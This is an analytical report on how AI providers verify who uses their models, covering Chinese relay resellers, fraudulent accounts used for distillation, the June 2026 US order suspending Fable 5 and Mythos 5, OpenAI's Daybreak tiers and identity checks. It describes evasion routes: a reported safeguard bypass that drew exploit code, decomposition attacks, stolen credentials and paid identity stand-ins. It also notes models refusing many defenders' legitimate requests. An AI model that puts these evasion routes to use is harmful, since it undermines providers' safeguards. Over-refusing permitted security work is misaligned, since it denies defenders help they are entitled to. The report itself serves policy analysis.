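Customers pay the reseller, so the AI provider never sees their cards or bank accounts. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 relay services and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency, mostly *stablecoins*, whose value follows that of an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

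Qian and Feldman support Chainalysis's finding that resellers take payment through Chinese payment apps, but neither confirms the 40% figure. Even if the 100 services were a random sample, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points. Chainalysis also attributes the ban to the US government, but the AI companies imposed it themselves.

In the days after American companies released new models, payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rose above their normal level. Chainalysis suggests that buyers wanted quick access to the new capabilities but acknowledges that it cannot confirm the cause from the data. MiniMax's switch within 24 hours is consistent with that explanation. Ordinary curiosity could also explain the rise, since the engineers WIRED interviewed were eager to try each new Claude model.

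### Warnings from Beijing

On 8 June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security, which is responsible for intelligence and counter-espionage, warned developers about the relays, as Jiang (2026) reports in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*. The ministry said that some operators stored customers' data without adequate encryption and that others might leak or sell it. It distinguished these operators from legitimate relay services and advised developers to use authorised platforms.

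MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) interpreted the warning as a sign that Beijing was extending its scrutiny from AI developers to intermediaries. A China News Service (中新网) headline, *AI中转站，面临整治“风暴”* (2026), had already announced a "storm" of enforcement against relay operators. Most of these businesses were probably already illegal in China, because AI services there need registration and a security assessment. Qian wrote in May that the authorities seldom punished small operators. Resellers were still advertising openly in the autumn.

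The ministry wanted to protect Chinese data and had no reason to help Anthropic enforce its ban. Its warning is therefore good independent evidence that the market exists, but it does not support the claims about particular laboratories.

### The accuser's interests

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses its February post to argue for export controls on advanced chips. It therefore has an interest in people believing its claim that these laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they took from American models.

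The public response was sceptical. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes online commentators who enjoyed the irony, because in 2025 Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. The settlement has no bearing on whether the accounts existed, though it may affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves.

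Lichtenberg's article includes no reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax, and Uren's includes none from Alibaba. Readers of either get only the accuser's version.

Anthropic's account numbers are more believable than the claims about how much the laboratories benefited. A company that wants customers and governments to trust its controls gains little by admitting that one reseller ran 20,000 false accounts on its service at the same time. Outsiders also have more trouble checking the benefit. CNAS, which favours strong measures against distillation, concedes that a direct test would require training the same model twice, with and without the extracted data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

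### What the counts leave out

If the attributions in provider reports are right, at least 24,000 accounts got past the checks. CNAS stresses that such figures include only campaigns that companies both detected and disclosed, and thinks the real volume is probably far larger.

Two independent searches could give a rough estimate of the total. If one search finds *n*<sub>1</sub> relays, another finds *n*<sub>2</sub>, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is

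*N* ≈ *n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub> / *m*

If an AI provider had found 2,000 relays in its own logs and 500 were among Team Cymru's 10,867, the estimated total would be about 43,000. The formula assumes that relays missed by one search are no harder for the other to find. Well-hidden relays would probably escape both, so the estimate would still be too low. Neither Markovic nor Anthropic reports such a comparison.

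The share of harmful use is even harder to estimate. Every Chinese customer of a reseller breaks Anthropic's regional rule, but a student who wants help with an essay does much less harm than a laboratory that copies Claude's skills. A count of closed accounts includes both. The resellers could tell these customers apart better than the provider can, but they have no reason to publish their customer lists.

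Anthropic tries to detect huge numbers of repetitive requests concentrated on a few valuable skills. Someone trying to exploit a single flaw in a hospital's software might need fewer than the 690 exchanges the average account made in the February campaigns. If they used a reseller, their requests would reach Anthropic from the same accounts as hundreds of programmers' questions about their own bugs.

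## Nationality and ownership, two legal tests the signals could not answer

Resellers mislead a provider about who is using an account. In June 2026, Anthropic faced a rule that it could not have complied with using its signals, even if every customer had been honest, because the rule depended on nationality.

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company to block every foreign national from using them, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night.

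### The order and its withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

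*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, quotes the letter. Anthropic needed a licence before it could provide either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", and it risked civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
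| 12 June | Commerce imposes the licence requirement; Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts listed organisations, for Mythos 5 only |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

The exemption of 26 June covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that the exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. For these users, Commerce had replaced the nationality test with a list of employers, which is much easier to apply because a provider can ask each organisation who works there.

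### Exports that never leave the country

Export controls can apply to technology shared within the United States. *Deemed exports*, guidance from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, defines a *deemed export* as sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person who is in the United States. If an American chip company shows a controlled design to a Norwegian engineer in its Boston office, the law treats this as an export to Norway, and the company may need the same licence as if it had sent the design there.

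For someone with ties to several foreign countries, their most recent citizenship or permanent residence generally counts. An Indian citizen who later becomes a permanent resident of Canada would count as Canadian. If a person's status is unclear, the Bureau looks at their family, professional, financial and employment ties.

Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have followed this rule for decades, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out. They use written plans that set out who may see controlled technology and how they screen staff. But an employer knows its staff and can ask each one for documents, whereas Anthropic described its product as a commercial model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people".

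Lawyers disagreed about whether the rule covered those people. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that a model's *weights*, the numbers that make it up, stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on the weights would therefore affect some of Anthropic's employees but not ordinary users. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export.

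In the government's favor, the regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the letter restricted the models and did not mention individual answers. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later.

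### Who counted as foreign

Sources disagree about whether the order barred permanent residents. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, wrote that the government limited access to US nationals, which would exclude green card holders. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* reports a rumour that the researcher Andrej Karpathy lost access to his employer's models, but adds that his green card exempted him.

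The second reading has much better support. The letter used "foreign person", which Harvard Law Review traces to a definition in the export regulations that excludes lawful residents. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* likewise exempts citizens, green-card holders and protected persons, such as refugees and people with asylum. Much of the confusion probably arose because people often use "foreign national" and "foreign person" as synonyms, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* notes.

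This makes the test harder to apply than a nationality check. A French passport proves that its holder is French, but she may also have a green card or a US passport, and either would entitle her to use the models.

### Honest signals from the wrong people

None of the usual signals reliably shows whether a user is American, because foreigners can have them for ordinary reasons and Americans can lack them.

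| Signal | Barred person who has it | Permitted person who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| US IP address | Student in Ohio on a visa | American living in Berlin |
| US payment card | The same student, who has a local bank account | American with only a German account |
| Email at a US company | French engineer in the company's Paris office | American who works for a Japanese carmaker |
| Device set to US English and a US time zone | Tourist in New York | American whose laptop is on Berlin time |
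| Years of ordinary use | Any long-standing foreign customer | American who signed up yesterday |

Combining the signals does not solve the problem. The Norwegian engineer in Boston and the American at the next desk both have a local IP address, an American payment card, their employer's email domain and a laptop set to Boston time. Because the two are about equally likely to show these signals, the evidence barely changes the odds that either of them is permitted.

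Many users also reach a model through another company's software. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned customers that foreign employees might be using the models through internal tools or automated agents. Even if Anthropic had verified that such a customer was an American company, it might still not have known which employee had written a prompt.

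### What a perfect location signal would get wrong

Population figures give a sense of how large the error would be if a provider had a perfectly accurate signal of whether someone is in the United States and admitted everyone who is.

The Congressional Research Service puts the foreign-born population at 50.4 million in 2025, or 14.7% of residents. This includes naturalised citizens, so the number of non-citizens is

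50.4 million × (1 − *n*)

where *n* is the share who have naturalised. If *n* is one half, which is close to the share in recent census surveys, the provider would admit about 25 million non-citizens. At 40% it would admit 30 million, and at 60% it would admit 20 million.

The order did not bar all of them, because some have green cards or protected status. If half do, the provider would wrongly admit the other half, about 12.6 million people.

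The number of Americans abroad is less certain because the government does not formally track people who leave. Global Citizen Solutions' *From Destination to Departure* cites two estimates, an official one of 4.4 million in 2022 and one from an association of Americans overseas of 5.5 million for October 2024. The provider would refuse all of these Americans, although the order permitted them to use the models.

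| Group | Approximate number | Under the order | With a perfect location signal |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Non-citizens in the US with a green card or protected status | 12.6 million | Permitted | Admitted |
| Other non-citizens in the US | 12.6 million | Barred | Admitted |
| US citizens abroad | 4.4–5.5 million | Permitted | Refused |

The signal would exclude about 99.7% of the roughly 7.7 billion people who are not US citizens. That would be an excellent result for a payment company's fraud detector, but the Commerce letter set no tolerable error rate, so any one of the millions of people it missed could put Anthropic in breach.

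These figures count residents, and nobody has published how many of them used Fable 5. Students and software engineers on visas may well use AI more than the average resident, which would make the error among users larger.

Other US rules define the permitted group differently. CustomsMobile's *United States person or U.S. person* reproduces a definition from a regulation on transfers of sensitive data. The definition counts anyone in the United States as a US person, and one of its examples is a citizen of a "country of concern" who is in the United States. Under that definition, a perfect location signal would admit only US persons, but it would still miss Americans abroad.

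### Why Anthropic refused everyone

Anthropic explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The rule for setting thresholds shows why refusing everyone could be the cheapest response. With the figures above, about 3.7% of people in the United States would be barred. If wrongly refusing a customer costs $20, as in the earlier example, admitting users by location pays off only while the expected penalty for each barred user stays below

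$20 × 0.963 / 0.037 ≈ $520

In the BitGo sanctions case, OFAC started from a base penalty of $1,000 per transaction. The Commerce Department might have been more lenient or much harsher, and Anthropic had only a few hours to guess which.

The shutdown is good evidence that a large provider with all the usual signals did not trust them to apply a nationality rule overnight, but weaker evidence about what was technically possible. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that shutting off the models may also have served a political purpose. Anthropic opposed the order, and a total shutdown made the disruption it caused obvious to every customer. Whatever Anthropic's motives, the population figures support its claim that location could not stand in for nationality.

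One company's decision under threat of prosecution also doesn't show how a slower nationality check would have performed. With several months' notice, Anthropic might have reopened the models to customers who proved their status. Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days, so nobody learned how many permitted users would have completed such a check or how many barred users would have passed it. Anthropic began checking some customers' documents in July but said this was unrelated.

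### The dispute over the order

The government considered the danger urgent. According to Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious bypass and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the case that if officials believed foreign users could unlock dangerous cyber capabilities, it was cautious to stop access first and settle the technical argument later.

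Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before Congress in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that a letter of this kind did not need the review by other departments that a licence application receives.

Anthropic disputed the danger, reporting that every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability. The company has an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could try to repeat the test. Anthropic still trained a new safeguard, which blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases.

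Others objected to how the government had acted. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked for the evidence and criteria behind the order, and whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warned that users in allied countries now knew they could lose access to a model overnight.

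The order also fit its stated legal basis poorly. Mayer Brown explains that Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but required a licence for every foreign person. This broad requirement meant a Russian agency could not get round the order by setting up a company in Portugal. But it also shut out Portuguese hospitals that wanted to find their own vulnerabilities, and it did nothing about an American who worked for the Russian agency. A provider could therefore verify every user's nationality correctly and still make serious mistakes about who is dangerous.

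### Who owns the customer

Companies raise a similar problem. In September 2025, Anthropic barred from its services any company majority-owned by entities in regions it does not support, such as China, wherever the company operates. Its competitors had different rules. In July 2026, the Financial Times found that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026).

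The sales were lawful, even though the Pentagon has put all three parent companies on a list of firms with alleged military links. Alibaba is challenging its listing in court. US export controls applied to particular entities and places, and Singapore was not one of those places. The News International's summary should be read with some caution because it describes Fable and Mythos as still blocked ten days after Commerce had lifted the controls, but both providers confirmed the sales.

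OpenAI told the newspaper that it blocks direct access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. It added that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access". Google said that its services were available in Singapore and that its terms forbid distillation. Neither company suggested that it had relied on a false signal, so the case is evidence of a difference in policy rather than evasion.

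Under the export regulations, a company's nationality depends on where it is incorporated, while Anthropic's rule depends on who owns it. The same customer can therefore pass one rule and fail the other, as the table shows for four invented companies.

| Company | Location and invoice | June order | Anthropic's ownership rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporated in Singapore, Chinese-owned | Singapore | Barred | Barred |
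| Incorporated in Singapore, locally owned | Singapore | Barred | Allowed |
| Incorporated in the US, Chinese-owned | US | Allowed, except for foreign staff | Barred |
| Incorporated in the US, American-owned | US | Allowed, except for foreign staff | Allowed |

The first two companies look the same to a provider. Each has a real office in Singapore, a local IP address, a working email domain and a bank account that pays its invoices on time. An invoice identifies the company that owes the money, but finding out who owns that company means checking its share register, which may list only another company in another country.

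Even with registers that identify every owner, a provider may still have to decide how to count indirect ownership. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a firm in Singapore. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company a 36% minority stake in the firm. But the Chinese company controls the holding company, which controls the firm, so a rule that follows control down the chain would treat the firm as Chinese-owned.

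Exporters of AI chips have the same difficulty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates checks of invoices and shipping papers as having low effectiveness, because companies can forge documents or hide behind obscure corporate structures. It rates locating a chip by signal delay as highly effective, but this only establishes where the chip is. To check ownership, it recommends searching corporate filings for links to restricted companies, which it rates as moderately effective.

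They also warn that such a search can only screen customers before a sale, not monitor them afterward. If a Chinese company buys the locally owned firm in Singapore, Anthropic's rule will bar the firm, which it allowed the day before. The firm can keep the same office, bank, email domain and laptops, so the provider may see no change in its signals.

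## Identity checks for sensitive AI capabilities, and what they leave unproved

Anthropic had no quick way to check its customers' nationality in June 2026, but an AI company with more time can ask people for identity documents. OpenAI has done this since February 2026 for customers who want its models to refuse fewer requests about hacking. It first called the programme Trusted Access for Cyber and now calls it Daybreak. Anthropic also asks some Claude users for documents for a wider range of reasons.

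### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from a programmer who wants to repair the code or from someone who wants to break into a system that runs it. OpenAI therefore let individuals verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and let security teams ask to join an invitation-only scheme for more permissive models. Automated monitors still checked everyone's requests for suspicious activity.

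In April, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less, for security companies, organisations and researchers that OpenAI had vetted. The company wanted "clear, objective criteria" for access, such as KYC checks, and did not think it should decide centrally who may defend themselves. Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

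The next models came in May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access levels differed. When asked for code that exploits a published flaw, GPT-5.5 refused an ordinary user but wrote the code for a verified defender. It would not run the code against a live system even for the defender, whereas GPT-5.5-Cyber would.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) divided the programme into two tiers, Blue and Red, in August. At the end of November, OpenAI described these levels of access:

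| Level | Who can apply | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | General models with ordinary safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations, governments | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on newer general models, and GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations, with separate approval | The newest specialised cyber model |

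Red access allows far more than Blue access. In August, OpenAI tested how often its models completed requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%.

Blue is still useful for work such as malware analysis, where OpenAI's filters had blocked legitimate requests. The leading models had been refusing many defenders' requests at high rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). But for the riskiest requests, an individual who passed the document check gained almost nothing. The large gain came with Red, which OpenAI now offers only to organisations, though some individuals have it as an exception.

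### What a document and a hardware key add

Individuals who apply to OpenAI for trusted access go through a government ID check, know-your-customer (KYC) checks and a review of other signals, such as the health of their device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that Persona, a company that verifies identities for other businesses, runs the process. OpenAI thus still uses proxy signals, but in addition to an ID document.

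An identity document gives the provider a government's record that a person with this name and face exists, which a payment card, an IP address and an email account do not. It also makes a refusal harder to get around. A refused applicant can open a new email account in a minute, but she has only one or two passports. If the provider checks new applicants against those it has refused, she needs someone else's document or help.

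The document check happens only once, so OpenAI also requires individuals to sign in with a hardware security key, a physical device that holds a secret cryptographic key and never releases it. OpenAI does not accept passkeys stored on a phone or in a password manager, and it asks each new device for signed information about its model. In August, OpenAI announced that the requirement would start on 1 September, but it later gave existing users until 1 October.

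A hardware key is far better evidence of a returning user than a device fingerprint, because an impostor can't reproduce the key's response without the secret stored inside it. However, someone who borrows the key and can unlock it can still sign in.

Under OpenAI's rules, an individual who loses access because she switched off the required security settings must restore them and then verify her identity again. This is sensible because someone else could have taken over the account while it was less well protected, which makes the earlier document check weaker evidence of who controls it.

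### Vetting an organisation

OpenAI reviews organisations separately. It may ask what the organisation does in cybersecurity, which tasks it wants the model for and which workspace it will use. An administrator must approve and submit the application. OpenAI says a contract or purchase does not guarantee access.

After an organisation is approved, access is off by default, and its administrators turn it on for particular staff or projects. Administrators can confirm who works there now, which an email domain does not show.

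For business customers, OpenAI may verify the organisation instead of each employee, which leaves much of the decision about individuals to the employer. In May, organisations could also simply attest that their own sign-in system resisted *phishing*, in which an attacker tricks a user into revealing credentials. OpenAI may therefore know a company well but know very little about the employee who writes the prompts. The employer is better placed to know that person, but OpenAI has to trust that the employer checked.

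Organisations that want to use GPT-6 Cyber need a further approval and must send their API requests from an IP address on an *allowlist*, a list of addresses from which OpenAI accepts requests.

### Why the same IP address now means more

When a stranger opens an account, the provider depends on a database company's inferences about the IP address. With an allowlist, the provider does not need these inferences, because it knows which organisation it is dealing with and compares the address with ones agreed in advance.

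Suppose a provider has vetted a hospital and receives a request with the hospital's access key. Before looking at the address, it sees a 1% chance that someone has stolen the key. Assume that 99% of genuine requests come from the hospital's listed network, which is in the expected country, and that 80% of thieves can appear to be in that country. If the provider checks only the country, a match leaves a probability of theft of

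0.01 × 0.8 / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.8%

This is hardly better than the original 1%. If only one thief in a hundred can send traffic from the hospital's own network, a match with the allowlist leaves

0.01 × 0.01 / (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.01%

The figures are invented, but the difference has a real cause. A thief can easily find a relay in the right country, but he has to get inside one particular network to pass the allowlist.

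Unlike the hardware key, the allowlist also protects access keys, because a copied access key is much less useful if it works only from the hospital's network.

An address on the allowlist does not identify a person, because a visitor or an intruder who has taken over a hospital computer may have the same address as the staff. The allowlist also depends on the earlier vetting, so if OpenAI approved a front company by mistake, the list would admit it.

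### When the check itself goes wrong

By mid-November, OpenAI had found a fault in its verification process. It removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, apologised for "our error" and invited the users to reapply under current requirements, but did not promise to restore their access.

OpenAI has not said how many people this affected, what the fault was or how long it lasted. The users may all have been legitimate defenders whose checks were incomplete, or some may have been people OpenAI would have refused. Either way, a stronger kind of evidence did not prevent a failure that affected many accounts at once. A software fault can affect every applicant who goes through the same step, whereas a forger has to fool the check each time.

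OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the identity checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". OpenAI relies on other safeguards to reduce the remaining risk, and may block requests even from approved users. An evaluation of the programme should therefore measure how much misuse the checks prevent, but OpenAI has not published an estimate.

### Which Claude users have to show a document

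Anthropic introduced document checks in April 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says they apply to "a few use cases". Anthropic may ask users for verification when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. Anthropic mentioned only identity verification in an earlier version of the page and has since added businesses.

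An individual must show a physical, government-issued photo ID, such as a passport, driving licence or national identity card. A business must give its legal name, address and registration number, and the person acting for it must also show an ID. As with OpenAI, Persona handles the documents.

Anthropic says it may also ask for a live selfie, which would make a stolen passport much harder to use.

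Anthropic's new privacy policy, in effect since 8 July, lets it ask users to verify their age or identity "in certain circumstances". Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* notes that the policy does not specify them. According to Wallstreetcn's *突发！Anthropic即将启用实名制刷脸*, the change covers individual plans (Free, Pro and Max) but not organisational ones (Team and Enterprise). Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* quotes Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, as saying that the change applied to "a small subset of users".

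These checks would not have been enough to comply with the June 2026 order on foreign nationals. Gizmodo points out that most US states do not record citizenship on driving licences, and that foreigners living in the country on a visa can get them. A provider could therefore confirm that a licence is genuine without learning whether its holder is American.

Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that some Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, lost their accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. If it was, Anthropic used the passport as a proxy for something else, such as a connection with a region it does not serve. But a passport does not show where its holder lives or who employs them.

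### Bans and appeals

The figures closest to an error rate come from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026) reports that Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000.

These numbers allow very different estimates of how many bans were mistakes. If the reversed bans were the only mistakes, 0.4% of all bans were wrong. But Anthropic reversed 10.6% of the bans that users appealed, and if the same share of unappealed bans were wrong, there were about 1.2 million mistakes. People with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the second estimate too high. But some of them may not have appealed, which would make the first too low, and Anthropic may have rejected valid appeals, so the true number could lie outside this range. The figures also cover bans for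 every reason, so they don't show how often the document checks fail.

One banned user in 袁's article lived in mainland China. He had used his account for more than a year when Anthropic closed it because its system flagged him as under 18. He was an adult, so the stated reason was wrong, but Anthropic's regional rule barred him anyway. If he had appealed and lost, the ban would have counted as correct.

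Anthropic earned about 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from customers it later found had broken its rules. 袁 puts this at $1.65–2.31 billion. These customers had paid, which is one more reason not to treat a successful payment as evidence that a customer has permission.

### Workers hired under other people's names

An organisation that vouches for its employees may be wrong about who they are. In July 2025, the US Justice Department announced that an Arizona woman had been sentenced to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean IT workers get jobs at 309 American companies. The scheme used 68 stolen American identities and brought in more than $17 million.

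The month before, the department had announced other cases in which North Korean workers had obtained jobs at more than 100 US companies. In one case, the conspirators used the identities of over 80 Americans. These numbers come from investigations, so they leave out any workers who were never caught.

The prosecutions concerned wages and stolen data, not restricted AI models, but they show how a check that relies on the employer could fail. If one of these companies had received access to a cyber model, it could honestly have confirmed that the worker was on its staff. He would have had a company account and might have connected through the company's network, so he would have passed an allowlist check too.

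### Stolen access

A criminal can also take over an account after a real customer has passed the checks. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a market in hijacked AI accounts. Kirk works for Okta, which sells sign-in security, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

In February 2025, Microsoft reported a larger case, in which a group it calls Storm-2139 had used customers' exposed credentials to get into AI services, including Microsoft's, and had sold access to others. The buyers produced illicit material, including sexual images of celebrities. Stronger identity checks at sign-up would not have helped, but better protection of the credentials might have.

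### Willing stand-ins

In November 2026, reports appeared of people passing Claude's identity check for others. *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026) traces the story to two news outlets. The Indonesian outlet Tirto.id described a viral post whose author claimed to have paid villagers in Sumatra to verify their identities so he could resell the accounts. The Hong Kong outlet HK01 found advertisements for accounts in Indonesians' names at 350 to 2,400 yuan (very roughly $50 to $350), depending on the subscription.

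Nobody has independently confirmed a sale linked to the viral post, and the sellers did not guarantee that Anthropic would leave the accounts open. Bhyllabus l'énigme's *Promo Saham Gratis, Jasa KYC Claude, dan Risiko Identitas Warga Desa* (2026), a 9 November blog post on the claims, treats the circulating pictures as records of what people posted, not as proof. The advertisements are better evidence that sellers expect demand than that they can deliver.

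The blog post mentions a similar story about an Indonesian share-trading app that gave new users free shares worth 100,000 rupiah. People supposedly registered poor villagers, sold the shares and paid the villagers in rice. That story is also unconfirmed, but an identity with little commercial value to its owner may be worth much more to somebody who wants an account.

A willing stand-in is harder to detect than a forger because she has a genuine document and her own face. According to Antipov, Persona rejected more than 27 million selfies for signs of fraud across all its customers in the first half of 2026. About 86% involved fake images or other imitations shown to the camera, which a stand-in does not use. The total excludes fraud that passed the checks.

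In September, Persona introduced a system that re-examines suspicious identity checks after they are complete, which might catch one person or agent behind many stand-ins. It is not known whether Anthropic uses it.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* concludes from Qian's research that each new control has produced a matching evasion market and has not reduced unauthorised access overall. The evidence for the evasion markets is stronger than the evidence that access has not fallen, because nobody has measured total unauthorised access and a market can exist even if most people refuse to pay its prices. The cheapest advertised account costs nearly 200 times as much as an average US phone verification, although the price may include a subscription. That price should discourage many casual users, but not a well-funded organisation.

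Some of the harm may fall on the stand-ins. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* warns that parts of the market may exploit people who hand over biometric data. If the buyer of an account uses it to commit a crime, investigators will first find the name of a villager who may never have used Claude.

### From the account holder to the purpose

The checks address different weaknesses, and some cases pass all of them:

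| Who is using the account | Document check | Hardware key | Organisation review | IP allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with a stolen password | No help | Stops him | No help | Usually stops him |
| Outsider with a copied access key | No help | No help | No help | Usually stops him |
| Customer of a willing stand-in | No help | No help if she hands over the key | Stops him if only organisations qualify | Not used for individuals |
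| Employee hired under a stolen name | May stop him if he is checked personally | No help | No help | No help |
| Genuine employee who intends harm | No help | No help | No help | No help |

A genuine employee presents a different problem because his identity is not in doubt. In May, OpenAI wrote that wider access would require more confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Documents and keys help establish only who is using the model.

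Suppose the freelance researcher from Lyon passes the identity check and receives Blue access. A client hires her to test its website, but she asks the model to examine a competitor's website instead. Her passport and hardware key are the same for both jobs, and OpenAI has not seen the contract, which covers only the client's website.

OpenAI controls access through identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations. An attestation is the user's promise that her work is authorised. It may discourage her from lying and gives OpenAI grounds to act if she does, but it does not show that she is telling the truth. If the work involves testing a website, a provider could ask the client to publish a code in its domain's technical records, as services do when they check domain control. The code would show that the website's administrator had agreed to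 the test.

That solution fails for software that anyone can download. GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 serious vulnerabilities in the core of a popular operating system, and OpenAI is working with partners to disclose and repair them. A hostile researcher could study the same software on her own computer without anyone's permission. Her purpose would become clear only when she reported, sold or used the vulnerabilities.

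Intermediaries leave another gap in identity checks. OpenAI forbids ordinary Daybreak customers from reselling access or building it into products for others, but approved partners may use the models to serve their clients. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that only the partner has access, so clients receive the findings but not the model. The partner must then judge whether the client owns the systems in question. OpenAI accepts that it may know less about who customers are and what they want when they use a model through another company's platform.

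### Should everyone have to verify?

The best argument for checking every user is that dangerous work can look harmless. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes *decomposition attacks*, in which someone splits a harmful question into ordinary ones and combines the answers. If only some requests require verification, the attacker can try to ask only questions that don't require it. A check at sign-up would at least leave a record of who asked them.

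Universal checks would also make bans more effective. Some of the 11.4 million accounts Anthropic banned presumably belonged to people who had returned after an earlier ban. If accounts required an identity document, these people would need another person's identity each time they returned. Wallstreetcn also argues that when an AI agent causes damage while acting for someone, the provider needs to know who gave the instructions.

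Money is not the main obstacle to identity checks. Wybitul estimates that a basic check costs less than $2 per user, so checking the 10 million accounts in the earlier example would cost up to $20 million. If 1% of permitted users could not complete the check, and each refusal cost $20, that would add $2 million. Even if the check stopped all 100 prohibited users, it would cost about $220,000 for each of them. That is a lot for a fraud department, but it might be worth paying if one of those users could disable a hospital.

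The calculation leaves out the harms that opponents care about most. It values the exclusion of 100,000 people at $20 each, though some may need the service for work or education. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, temporary paper documents or digital IDs, so someone waiting for a replacement licence may have no acceptable ID. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region.

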